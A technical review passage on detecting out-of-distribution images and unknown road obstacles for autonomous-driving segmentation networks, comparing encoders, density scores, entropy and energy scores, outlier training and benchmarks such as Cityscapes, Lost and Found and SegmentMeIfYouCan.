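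b′ = b ⊙ exp(s(a)) + t(a),

where s and t are small neural networks and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Because a is unchanged, anyone can compute s(a) and t(a) again and undo the step.

Suppose a and b are single numbers and b is about 2a in the training images. A step with s = 0 and t(a) = −2a maps the typical point (1, 2) to (1, 0) and the unusual point (1, −2) to (1, −4). The flow gives the unusual point a density lower by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, because its two values don't fit the relation between a and b, even though each value is normal on its own (b is about −2 whenever a is about −1).

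### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short vector and then rebuilds the image from it. Its reconstruction error is

e(x) = (1/m) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²,

where xⱼ are the m pixel values of the image and x̂ⱼ the rebuilt ones. If developers train it only on Cityscapes, they can hope that it rebuilds German streets well and unfamiliar scenes badly.

Reconstruction error can miss unfamiliar scenes and flag familiar ones. Dense fog removes fine detail and leaves a smooth grey image that is easy to reconstruct, while a familiar street full of leaves and railings is hard to reconstruct. One detector that Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe therefore combines the reconstruction error with the classifier's features and softmax values. But its developers also had to train it on out-of-distribution examples, so it may work less well on kinds they didn't include.

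Keser and colleagues tested autoencoders differently, using the compressed vector in place of a pretrained encoder's vector. At a threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes validation images, these monitors also accepted 56% to 94% of images from Lost and Found, a dataset of real objects lying on German roads. They accepted 81% to 90% of images with synthetic rain. The layer sizes imply that the autoencoder worked on images of 224 by 224 pixels, so an object 30 pixels wide in a full Cityscapes-sized image would have shrunk to about three pixels. These results suggest that 2,975 images are too few to learn good features from scratch, but they provide little evidence about reconstruction error.

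### Testing a batch of frames

Averaging scores over many images can reveal a change that is too small to detect in one. If drizzle lowers the average in-distribution score by half a standard deviation, single images give an AUROC of only 0.64. The average over 100 independent images has one tenth the standard deviation, so the same change amounts to five standard deviations and the AUROC rises above 0.999.

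Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) applies this idea to whole feature vectors. It compares a batch of new vectors q with training vectors p:

MMD² = E k(p, p′) + E k(q, q′) − 2 E k(p, q).

E is an average over pairs, and k is a similarity function such as exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²). The result is close to zero if new images resemble training images as much as images within each group resemble each other, and it grows as the two groups become less alike.

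*Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception* (2020) uses an autoencoder to measure the difference between driving datasets. It computes the reconstruction quality of every image and compares the two datasets' values using the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one set into the other. If four training images all have a quality of 30 and four new ones have 26, 26, 34 and 34, the means are equal but the distance is 4.

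Batch tests have drawbacks in a moving car. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 100 of them provide much less evidence than 100 independent images. Collecting 100 frames at 10 frames a second also takes ten seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres. A crate that appears in three of those frames would hardly change the result. An hour on one familiar avenue could trigger an alarm even if every image resembled the training data, because the mix of scenes would be much narrower than in the dataset. Batch tests therefore seem better suited to detecting slow changes, such as an ageing camera or a new season, than to deciding when to brake.

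### What the monitors detected

Keser and colleagues report using 12 datasets. Most of the test images were either Cityscapes images with added fog, raindrops, lens flare or objects, or real images from other datasets. These other datasets included ACDC, IDD and SegmentMeIfYouCan, a collection of unusual obstacles.

The normal images were the Cityscapes training set, except in the ACDC tests, where Keser and colleagues included ACDC's clear images. In the main text, these are part of the normal set, but in the appendix they are all of it. Either way, including them makes the tests more informative because they come from the same country and camera as the adverse images.

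The table gives FPR95, here the share of OOD images the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. All three columns use a normalizing flow, and their encoders are Grounding DINO's SwinB, CLIP's RN50x64 and DINOv2's ViT-G/14.

| Test images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Synthetic objects | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic fog, light | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
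| Synthetic fog, dense | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Synthetic lens flare | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Synthetic raindrops | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| ACDC fog | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| ACDC night | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| ACDC rain | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| ACDC snow | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| IDD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Grounding DINO with a flow is the best combination overall, but it misses about a third of the images with light synthetic fog or real rain. Without the segmentation accuracy at each fog level, it's hard to say whether missing light fog matters. For rain, Keser and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images show drops on the lens, while ACDC's mostly show wet roads and leftover moisture. That would explain the gap between synthetic and real rain, but ACDC's makers selected stretches where each condition was intense, which fits poorly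 with this explanation.

The choice of score matters as much as the encoder. On the synthetic objects, Grounding DINO has an FPR95 of 0.83 with average cosine similarity, 0.58 with a Gaussian mixture and 0.02 with a flow. CLIP improves only from 0.54 to 0.43. Picking the best of the 95 combinations of encoder and score on the test images makes its results look somewhat better than they would be on new data. But it does well on most of the datasets, so luck can't explain much of its lead.

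More accurate detection is slower. Grounding DINO's SwinB encoder processes 16 full-size images a second on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card, which is slightly slower than the Cityscapes camera recorded them. CLIP's RN50x64 processes 31. Keser and colleagues propose checking only every few frames or shrinking the images first, but shrinking could hide small objects. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), on search-and-rescue drones, evaluates shift detectors by latency as well as accuracy because drones have little computing power on board.

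### Scores from the segmentation network itself

A monitor could avoid the extra encoder by using numbers that the segmentation network already computes. The softmax value, the obvious candidate, can be misleading. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and it labelled around 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 0.95.

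Researchers have proposed many replacements. The energy score is log Σ exp(z_c), where z_c is the network's raw score for class c before the softmax. ODIN divides the raw scores by a constant above 1 to reduce exaggerated confidence, and slightly alters the input to raise the top class's score. GradNorm uses the network's gradients, which describe how small changes in its parameters would affect its output.

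Keser and colleagues computed seven such scores from a DeepLabv3+ network trained on Cityscapes. The table compares five of them, by AUROC, with monitors that use a separate encoder and a flow.

| Score | Lost and Found | Synthetic objects | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic raindrops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| ODIN | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Entropy of the softmax | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
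| Nearest training images | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CLIP's ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Grounding DINO's SwinB | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The energy score is no better than chance on any of the four. The test is hard for these scores because most of them were designed for networks with one output per image. A segmentation network has one output per pixel, and a small crate barely changes an average over two million pixels. The same scores may do better if computed for each pixel separately.

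Keser and colleagues conclude that large pretrained encoders clearly outperform other features. The table supports this for unfamiliar objects, but for weather, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs does better than CLIP's ResNet-50, and GradNorm nearly matches Grounding DINO without a second encoder. A team mainly worried about fog would have options that need less computation.

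### Scores and segmentation errors

A monitor is useful only if the images it rejects are ones the perception model gets wrong. To test this, Keser and colleagues took three DeepLabv3+ networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on IDD's images of Indian streets. They ranked these images by their Grounding DINO flow scores and kept only those most like Cityscapes.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 mIoU | ResNet-101 mIoU | MobileNetV3 mIoU |
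|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Top 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| Top 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Top 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

mIoU rises at every step for all three networks, so the score does carry some information about errors. But the gain is small for the amount of data discarded. Throwing away three quarters of the images raises the ResNet-50 network's mIoU by 5.8 points, and at 49.38 it is still far below the 80 or so that good networks reach on Cityscapes. If mIoU behaved like a simple average over images, which is only roughly true, the discarded images would have an mIoU of about 41.7. The images that the monitor considers most and least trustworthy would then differ by less than eight points.

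Part of the gain may arise because the Indian images most like Cityscapes are easier, with wide paved roads and clear edges, rather than because they are more familiar to the network. A network trained on IDD might also do better on these images, and testing one on the same subsets would show how much of the gain comes from easier scenes.

This experiment also conflicts with the perfect result for IDD in the earlier table. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, the monitor rejects practically every Indian image, so a car using that threshold would reject the top 25% too. Keser and colleagues avoided this by ranking the Indian images only against each other. They also assumed that rejected images cause no harm, as if a perfectly reliable driver took over each time. Dario and colleagues stress that an unfamiliar image need not produce an error, and the modest gains here are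 consistent with that.

### Recognising the camera instead of the street

A monitor could reach an FPR95 of zero on IDD by detecting Indian traffic or by detecting a different camera. IDD's images differ from those of Cityscapes in sensor, lens and processing as well as in auto-rickshaws and road edges, and the test can't separate these causes.

Networks can often recognise which dataset an image came from, which is a concern when using image features to detect unfamiliar scenes. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) trained networks to identify the source of images from several large web collections. They were right more than 62% of the time in all 20 combinations tested, and more than 80% of the time in 16. *Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Jaipuria, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to tell apart five driving datasets, including BDD100K and Mapillary.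 Replacing half of the images in two of them with synthetic ones made the datasets harder to distinguish.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that much of a network's ability to identify which collection an image came from depends on traces of image size. Their networks identified the source of images from three web collections with 84% to 87% accuracy (chance is 33%). When they gave one network 1,000 computer-generated textures with no recognisable content, all 100 by 100 pixels, it assigned 808 to the collection where that size is most common. Accuracy rose to 88–89% when they trained networks only on the distortion left by shrinking an image and enlarging it again.

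To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by their DINOv2 vectors without using the dataset labels. The groups matched the true sources only 47% of the time, which they call near chance. That description may go too far, because grouping shows whether the source is the largest difference among the images, and a real difference in content could easily be smaller than the difference between a beach and a kitchen. A simple classifier on the same vectors reached 67% accuracy.

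Encoders also retain traces of the camera. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders on images with 95% of the content masked. A simple classifier identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera with an accuracy above 20% for every CLIP-type encoder and above 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance. They also photographed 730 scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Encoders were worse at finding the matching photograph of a scene when the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the query.

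A density model like Keser and colleagues' can still react to such traces, even though it is trained without dataset labels and so is not directly rewarded for learning them. Every Cityscapes image comes from the same camera setup, so the features vary very little along any camera-related direction, and a mixture model or flow scores a small deviation along that direction as highly unusual.

The edited images have a similar problem, because the software that adds an object may leave traces across the whole image. Ramos and colleagues mention that CLIP-type encoders can detect generated images. A fair control would pass normal Cityscapes images through the same software without adding anything. Traces can't fully explain the results, though, because Grounding DINO accepts 36% of images with light synthetic fog and none with dense fog, even though both go through the same kind of processing.

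The ACDC results are the best evidence that the monitors detect more than a change of camera. ACDC's normal and adverse images come from the same camera, yet the Grounding DINO monitor accepts only 2% of night images, 4% of snow images and 8% of fog images. The camera was behind the windscreen only for fog, rain and snow, but if the glass alone caused rejections, the monitor would not have accepted 35% of the rain images.

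*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) converts images into forms that keep only one kind of information, then tests how well a network can still recognise which dataset they came from. Depth maps, for example, keep the shape of a scene but not its texture. The same method could help with IDD. If a monitor could separate Cityscapes from IDD using depth maps alone, camera noise and compression would be much less likely to explain the separation.

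Detecting a new camera can be useful, because a developer who changes cameras would want to know. But a monitor's reaction to a new camera doesn't show whether it would detect an auto-rickshaw filmed with the old one.

### Encoders that ignore the weather

Developers usually want an encoder's features to stay the same when the weather changes, but a weather monitor needs them to change. DINOv2, for example, is trained to give nearly the same vector to differently cropped and coloured versions of an image. This helps in recognising a car in any light, but it may also remove signs of fog from the features.

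DINOv2's results fit this explanation. With a flow, it accepts 83% of images with light synthetic fog, 54% with dense fog and 80% with lens flare. With average cosine similarity, it accepts 30% of Lost and Found images, compared with 47% for Grounding DINO, so it isn't simply a weak encoder. An experiment by Ramos and colleagues also supports the explanation. They trained a CLIP-type encoder with and without strong alterations of the training images, and the alterations reduced the traces of processing in its vectors.

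The original DINO is a problem for this account because it also learned by matching altered views, yet one version of it with a flow accepts only 9% of images with dense fog and none with synthetic raindrops. Something else about DINOv2 must matter too. One possibility is its training images, which Keser and colleagues say include Cityscapes and ACDC. An encoder trained on fog images may represent fog differently from one that wasn't.

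Whether an encoder's insensitivity to fog is a fault depends on the perception model. Rein, which adapts DINOv2, scores about twice as high in ACDC's fog as the older HRNet when both use only Cityscapes labels. A fog warning could prevent serious errors in a car using HRNet but would stop a car using Rein for little reason. An encoder chosen without regard to the perception model cannot suit both, which weakens the case for monitors that work with any network.

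### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers monitor activity inside the perception model. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe an early method, from 2018, that records which neurons in a layer are active for each training image. If the training images produced only the patterns 1100 and 1101, where 1 marks an active neuron, the method flags a new image with the pattern 0011 because it differs from both in at least three places.

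*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) identifies the internal features that the last part of a landing model relies on to produce its estimate. At run time, a monitor checks whether those features are present and discards the prediction if they are not. The monitor is meant to catch images that look valid and produce a confident output even though the model has detected nothing relevant in them, which a comparison with the training set would not reveal.

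Other recent monitors give more information about what is unusual. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) uses a vision-language model to reason about real driving scenes while the vehicle operates, to detect both strange objects and ordinary objects in unusual situations. *AD4AD* (2026) compares eight methods that also locate the anomaly in the image. Keser and colleagues suggest that the text side of models such as CLIP could provide a verbal description of a shift, which would help an engineer tell whether fog or a new lens caused it.

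*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) tests two monitors on a vehicle with four cameras and three laser scanners. The first compares the outputs of a camera model and a lidar model. In one test, the camera model classified a poster as a truck, and the monitor exposed the error because the lidar model found no vehicle there. The second monitor flags unfamiliar scenes. The system records these scenes, and engineers retrain the perception model on them. The monitor then stops flagging them, so they count as in-distribution by the test used here, but someone still has to check separately that the retrained model labels them correctly.

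## Detecting objects outside the dataset's class list

A monitor that scores the whole image can reject a picture of a crate on the road, but it doesn't locate the crate. Researchers therefore also score each pixel separately. They count a pixel as in-distribution if it shows something that fits one of the 19 classes in the Cityscapes benchmark, whatever the weather, city or camera, so a car in thick snow is in-distribution but a sofa in the road is out-of-distribution.

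### How 19 classes came to mean "known"

Cityscapes scores only 19 classes and leaves out rare labels, so its class list was not meant to cover everything on a street. The list became a general test of novelty because so many networks were trained on Cityscapes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar objects in street scenes. It labels everything that fits a Cityscapes class as known, because most segmentation networks learn those classes. Such a network has 19 outputs, so it can only assign a pixel to one of those classes.

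The class definitions include more kinds of objects than the images show. Cordts and colleagues define "rider" to include people on horses, Segways, skateboards and wheelchairs, so a person on horseback counts as known even if no training image shows one, although the horse belongs to no scored class.

Cityscapes defines some labels that it doesn't score, which makes it less clear which objects count as anomalies. Chan, Lis and colleagues describe an anomaly in one place as an object that cannot be seen in the Cityscapes data, and in another as anything that doesn't clearly fit one of the 19 scored classes. A caravan meets only the second description, because Cityscapes labels caravans but doesn't score them.

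### Void pixels are a poor sample of the unknown

Only some of the pixels labelled void in Cityscapes are examples of unknown objects. Void includes animals and luggage, which are new kinds of object for the network, but also street lights, which stand in almost every street, and areas too distant or hidden to label, which may show ordinary cars. Annotators also chose void whenever they were unsure. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they disagreed on 4% of the pixels. Excluding every pixel that either had marked void reduced this to 2%, so about half of the disagreement involved void.

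Void pixels are part of the training images, so they aren't new to the network, even though they don't count toward the training error. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) therefore excludes them from its test as borderline cases.

Blum and colleagues trained a DeepLabv3+ network with an extra output for void and used that output as the OOD score. On images with pasted objects, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was 45.0%, compared with 12.9% for the ordinary softmax. The network's mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 80.3 to 70.4.

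The void output did worse on real obstacles. In tests by Chan, Lis and colleagues, it had an AUPRC of 9.2 on one set of road obstacles and 4.4 on another, compared with 15.7 and 30.1 for the softmax. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) suggest in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* that the void regions vary too little and are too specific to the dataset. Learning to recognize German street lights, for example, may not help a network detect a mattress on the road.

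### Rare examples and new kinds of object

A network trained on Cityscapes may fail on pedestrians lying on the ground, crashed cars and fallen trees, according to Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*. These all belong to the dataset's 19 classes, so more training images could teach the network to label them correctly. More images of those classes won't help it label a dog, because none of the 19 labels is correct for a dog.

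Some objects are hard to classify as known or unknown. Chan, Lis and colleagues mention cars, vans and rickshaws, and because of such cases they added a second task of finding anything on the road that isn't drivable surface, in either category.

A detector can also be useful when it flags an object whose class is on the list. In an example from *Fool Me Once* (Williams, Gadd and colleagues, 2021), a pedestrian stands much closer to the camera than any in the training data, and an ordinary network confidently labels the person's shirt as sky. The paper's detector flags the pedestrian as OOD. This is a false alarm according to the class list, but it would prevent a dangerous mistake.

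Researchers can also make a class unknown by withholding it from training. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) uses two versions of a BDD100K test built this way. Trains and motorcycles are unknown in both, but bicycles are unknown in only one, so whether a bicycle counts as unknown depends on which classes were withheld.

### Three obstacle benchmarks

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, wanted to detect lost cargo with a stereo camera very similar to the one used for Cityscapes. They placed objects such as pallets and balls on the road at 13 locations and labelled 2,104 frames from 112 video sequences. They labelled hazards even if Cityscapes already had a class for them, so children and bicycles count as obstacles in their data. Chan, Lis and colleagues removed the test images with obstacles from known classes, and most later comparisons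 with networks trained on Cityscapes should use that reduced version.

Published counts of the objects differ, evidently because they use different groupings. Pinggera and colleagues report 37 types, *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports 42, and Chan, Lis and colleagues count nine in the test images, or seven after the removal.

Fishyscapes has three parts. *Static* consists of Cityscapes validation images with objects pasted in from twelve classes of the Pascal VOC photo collection, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes. *Web* instead uses objects from pictures newly collected from the internet, which its makers planned to replace every three months so that nobody could tune a detector to them. The third part consists of selected Lost and Found images with new labels.

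SegmentMeIfYouCan consists of two sets of real photographs. RoadAnomaly21 has images from the web with unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has images of objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road ahead.

| Test images | Number | New objects | Scenery compared with Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, without known classes | 1,043 | 7 types | Similar camera, Stuttgart area, side streets and car parks |
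| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | 12 types, pasted in | Cityscapes itself, with synthetic fog in some images |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | Selected from Lost and Found | As in Lost and Found |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 26 types | Web images from around the world, with other cameras |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 31 types | Switzerland and Germany, with night, snow and varied road surfaces |

Researchers disagree about how much the scenery in Lost and Found differs from that in Cityscapes. Shoeb and colleagues treat the two datasets as the same domain because the light, camera settings and region match. Blum and colleagues call the street scenery in Lost and Found very different, with housing areas, industrial estates and large car parks. Both descriptions are accurate, and a detector that reacts to unusual paving will do worse on Lost and Found than one that reacts only to objects.

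*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises established tests for using city scenes too similar to those in Cityscapes. It proposes a benchmark, ComsAmy, that combines unfamiliar objects with varied weather.

### Softmax, entropy and energy

The simplest OOD score for a pixel is one minus its largest softmax value. Entropy uses all 19 values:

E = −(1/log 19) Σ p_c log p_c,

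where p_c is the probability of class c. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has the same share.

Suppose one pixel lies on a kerb, and the network gives road and sidewalk 0.5 each. Another lies on a crate, and the network gives road 0.5 and five other classes 0.1 each. The largest value is 0.5 in both cases, so the softmax score can't tell the pixels apart. The entropies are

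- kerb: (log 2)/(log 19) = 0.24
- crate: (0.5 log 2 + 0.5 log 10)/(log 19) = 0.51.

With a threshold of 0.3, entropy flags only the crate. Street images often cause confusion between two known classes, and Bevandić and colleagues found that the softmax score reacts mainly to object borders, small objects and distant parts of the scene. Entropy reduces this problem but doesn't help when the network is confident in a wrong class. If the network gives the crate pixel 0.98 for road and 0.02 for sidewalk, the entropy is 0.03, which is below the threshold.

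The energy score, −log Σ exp(z_c), is computed from the network's raw values z_c instead of its probabilities. The minus sign is used here so that higher scores are more suspicious. Suppose a network with only two classes gives one pixel raw values of 10 and 8, and another pixel 2 and 0. Both pixels get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but their energy scores are −10.1 and −2.1. The second pixel's score is higher because it matched neither class well, which the probabilities don't show.

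Shoeb and colleagues tested a score similar to energy, the largest raw value, on a network with a DINOv2 encoder. On Lost and Found, its AUPRC was 60.2, compared with 36.9 for softmax entropy. On RoadObstacle21, both scores have the same AUPRC, 42.73, which may be a copying error. Using energy does not guarantee a good detector. PEBAL, which combines energy with outlier training, reached an AUPRC of only 5.0 on RoadObstacle21.

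### Teaching the network to be unsure

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk changed the network instead of the score. They retrained a DeepLabv3+ network to give ordinary answers on Cityscapes and high entropy on *outliers*, images of other things. For a Cityscapes pixel with correct class y and an outlier pixel with probabilities p′, the training error is

(1 − λ)(−log p_y) + λ(−(1/19) Σ log p′_c).

The second term is smallest when every class has probability 1/19, so the network learns to spread its probability evenly across the classes for outliers. The weight λ was 0.9.

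The outliers came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. After removing images that contained Cityscapes classes, the researchers had 46,751 left. Each pass through the training data used all 2,975 Cityscapes training images and 297 random COCO images. Four passes were enough, so training used at most 1,188 COCO images.

On Lost and Found, the AUPRC of the entropy score rose from 46 to 76, and FPR95 (here the share of known pixels wrongly flagged) fell from 35% to 9%. mIoU on Cityscapes fell by only one point, from 90 to 89, but a weaker network lost four points.

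The second step uses logistic regression to predict whether a flagged region is a real object, based on features such as the region's size and average entropy. On Lost and Found, the original network made 1,242 errors at its best setting, counting both missed objects and false alarms. The two steps together reduced this to 598.

In their detailed results, the region check makes 714 errors on the original network and 598 on the retrained one at the same entropy threshold. It misses about 300 objects in both cases, so outlier training mainly removed false alarms at that threshold. The researchers trained the regression on labelled Lost and Found regions, holding out each region in turn for testing. Other frames showing the same object presumably remained in the training data, which would make the check look better than it would be on new objects.

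### Pasted objects

Many later methods cut objects out of COCO or a similar collection and paste them into street images, so that each image contains both known and unknown pixels. This can teach a network to recognise pasting. In one control test, Bevandić and colleagues pasted known objects from one Cityscapes image into another, and one of their four detectors seemed to react to the borders of the pasted objects.

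Test images made by pasting in objects have a similar problem. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues replaced the objects in Fishyscapes Web and improved the blending. The average precision of one feature-density detector fell from 61.2 to 30.4, while that of the softmax score barely changed (17.7 to 17.8). The new objects could explain some of the fall, but Blum and colleagues see it as a sign that the detector is sensitive to visual appearance.

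Williams and colleagues tried to prevent a detector from using signs of pasting to identify outliers. They pasted crops from ImageNet photographs into street images, street crops into ImageNet photographs, and crops from each collection into its own images. They also blurred the edges and matched the colours. On a test with pasted objects, this raised the IoU of a simple outlier detector from 0.26 to 0.41.

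### Pixels that no mask claims

A mask-based network such as Mask2Former doesn't label each pixel directly. It proposes N regions, each with a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1 at every pixel and a probability pᵢ(c) for each class. The support for class c at a pixel is

q_c = Σ pᵢ(c) mᵢ.

Unlike softmax values, the supports don't have to add up to one, so all 19 can be low at once. RbA ("rejected by all") therefore defines the OOD score as −Σ tanh(q_c), where tanh keeps very large supports from dominating the sum. If one mask covers a road pixel with a value of 0.98 and has a probability of 0.97 for road, the support for road is 0.95 and the score is −0.74. If a crate pixel has a total support of only 0.05, its score is −0.05, and this higher score means the pixel is more likely to be OOD.

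This works only with networks that divide the image in this way. The version in Shoeb and colleagues' comparison also has an encoder with about 200 million parameters, which they consider impractical for real-time use in a vehicle.

### The 2025 comparison

Shoeb and colleagues compared published methods on RoadObstacle21 and on Lost and Found without the known classes. The table shows a selection of the results in per cent. UEM and PixOOD use features from DINOv2, and embedding density fits a normalizing flow to features from a network trained on Cityscapes.

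| Method | Trained on outliers | RoadObstacle21 AUPRC | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | Lost and Found AUPRC | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | 95.12 | 0.08 | 79.25 | 22.57 |
| UEM | Yes | 94.38 | 0.10 | 81.04 | 1.45 |
| PixOOD | No | 88.90 | 0.30 | 85.07 | 4.46 |
| Entropy with outliers and region check | Yes | 85.07 | 0.75 | 77.90 | 9.70 |
| Maximum softmax | No | 15.72 | 16.60 | 30.14 | 33.20 |
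| Embedding density | No | 0.82 | 46.38 | 61.70 | 10.36 |

RbA is the best method on RoadObstacle21, but it scores 16 points lower on Lost and Found. New scenery can't explain the drop, because the scenery in Lost and Found is closer to RbA's training data. The share of obstacle pixels can't explain it either. Obstacles cover about 0.8% of the scored area in Lost and Found and 0.3% in RoadObstacle21, so even random scores would do slightly better on Lost and Found. RbA's FPR95 of 22.57% suggests that the network's outputs for some obstacles closely resemble those for a known class, perhaps because one of its masks covers them together with the road. Breaking down the results by object would test this.

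A method can score well on pixels and still miss many objects. In Chan, Lis and colleagues' tests, the entropy method with outlier training had a pixel-level AUPRC of 85.1 on RoadObstacle21. It found 211 of the 388 obstacles and raised 158 false alarms when a detection required an overlap above one half. Counting regions instead of pixels also changes how methods rank. Shoeb and colleagues report a region-level F1, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), averaged over several overlap thresholds. RbA has an F1 of 57 and a method called LR has 78, although LR's AUPRC is three points lower than RbA's.

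Both benchmarks score only the road area, so false alarms on buildings or trees don't count. A vehicle would need another component to find the road first. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether it might be more efficient to detect anything in that area that isn't road, which would make the 19 classes largely irrelevant to the task.

### New scenery mistaken for new objects

Bevandić and colleagues trained a separate network to distinguish Cityscapes images from ImageNet photographs, which represented all other visual content. The network rejected 93.76% of the pixels in Mapillary Vistas, even though those images mostly show familiar things such as roads, cars and buildings. A network trained with Vistas in place of Cityscapes rejected only 0.01% of Cityscapes pixels but 99.99% of the pixels in photographs without Cityscapes classes.

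They attribute this to the single camera used for all Cityscapes images, since the traces it leaves could be enough to tell the two groups apart. Vistas images come from many cameras, so camera traces don't separate the groups there.

This failure can be seen on RoadObstacle21 but not on Lost and Found, whose camera is too similar. Embedding density may be a severe example. Its AUPRC falls from 61.7 on Lost and Found to 0.8 on RoadObstacle21, barely above the 0.3 that random scores would reach. In Chan, Lis and colleagues' tests, it raised almost 11,000 false alarms in RoadObstacle21's 327 images, or about 34 per image. The benchmark labels patches of road that look different from their surroundings as "not obstacle", so a detector that reacts to unusual asphalt loses points.

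A different kind of road within Germany may be enough to cause such confusion, even without a change of camera. In *Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation*, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink (2020) applied a network trained on Cityscapes to A2D2, a dataset that also includes motorways and countryside. They used a second, small network to estimate the IoU of each outlined region from 75 features, such as the average entropy at its border, and flagged large regions with an estimated IoU below 0.5.

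The system caught 77.3% of the large tractors, a class that Cityscapes lacks, but tractors made up only 1.3% of the regions it flagged. Most of the others were woods and fields, motorway barriers, bridges and tunnels, and large trucks. The system flagged 0.82 regions per image, compared with 0.06 on the Cityscapes test images.

The class list determines whether flagging a motorway barrier is a false alarm. Guard rails aren't among the 19 scored classes, so the barrier is an unknown object under a strict reading of the list. Trucks are on the list, so a truck that fills half the image is a known object in an unfamiliar form.

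Oberdiek and colleagues converted each flagged region into a feature vector to help engineers sort such findings. An engineer who selects one tractor can then search for similar regions. The best encoder reached a mean average precision of 52.2%, where 100% would mean that every search lists all regions of the right class before any others. This is useful for deciding what to label next, but far from enough to separate new objects from new scenery automatically.

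### Tolerating new scenery

Williams and colleagues tested their detector on real scenes from WildDash and measured the mIoU of the pixels it kept. Their network kept 60% of pixels at an mIoU that the others reached only when they kept 20% to 30%. Many of the other methods trained on outliers did no better than plain softmax, although some had clearly beaten it on pasted objects. The test even favoured these methods over softmax, because the researchers had chosen the 1,000 images that the softmax network segmented worst.

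Shoeb and colleagues describe ATTA, which handles the two kinds of shift separately. It first uses simple features of the whole image to check whether the scenery has changed, and adapts the network if it has. It then looks for pixels that show unknown objects. This almost doubles the computing time, and ATTA's AUPRC of 76.3 on RoadObstacle21 is well below that of methods without such a step.

UEM's score for a pixel is essentially log p_out(f) − log p_in(f), where f is the pixel's feature vector, p_out is the density of outliers and p_in is the density of known classes. If snow makes a patch of road 100 times less likely under both densities, the score doesn't change, whereas a detector that uses only p_in would flag the road as an outlier. The changes cancel only to the extent that snow affects both densities equally. UEM's low FPR95 on both benchmarks is consistent with this explanation.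 UEM is a separate module, so it doesn't change the segmentation network's accuracy.

PixOOD reaches similar results without training on outliers, so much of the progress may come from DINOv2. Shoeb and colleagues' own test supports this, since plain softmax entropy reached an AUPRC of 42.7 on RoadObstacle21 with a DINOv2 encoder, far above the 15.7 listed for maximum softmax on an older network. DINOv2's huge training set probably included toys, sleighs and tree stumps, so these objects are new only to the part of the network that assigns the 19 labels.

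### Does outlier training give away the answer?

Blum and colleagues argue that a test with known images A and OOD images B can't show whether a detector separates A from everything else or only from B, so they kept most of their test images hidden and planned to keep changing the web objects. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that developers have a large collection of outliers for an open world. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether an object is still OOD once the network has trained on similar ones, and they worry that networks will overfit to the examples used in training.

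Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk reply that their training and test datasets are separate and had different purposes. Some Lost and Found objects, such as traffic cones, plastic bags and pieces of styrofoam, have no counterpart in their COCO images. They concede that others do, since the test data contain dogs and the outlier images contain cats.

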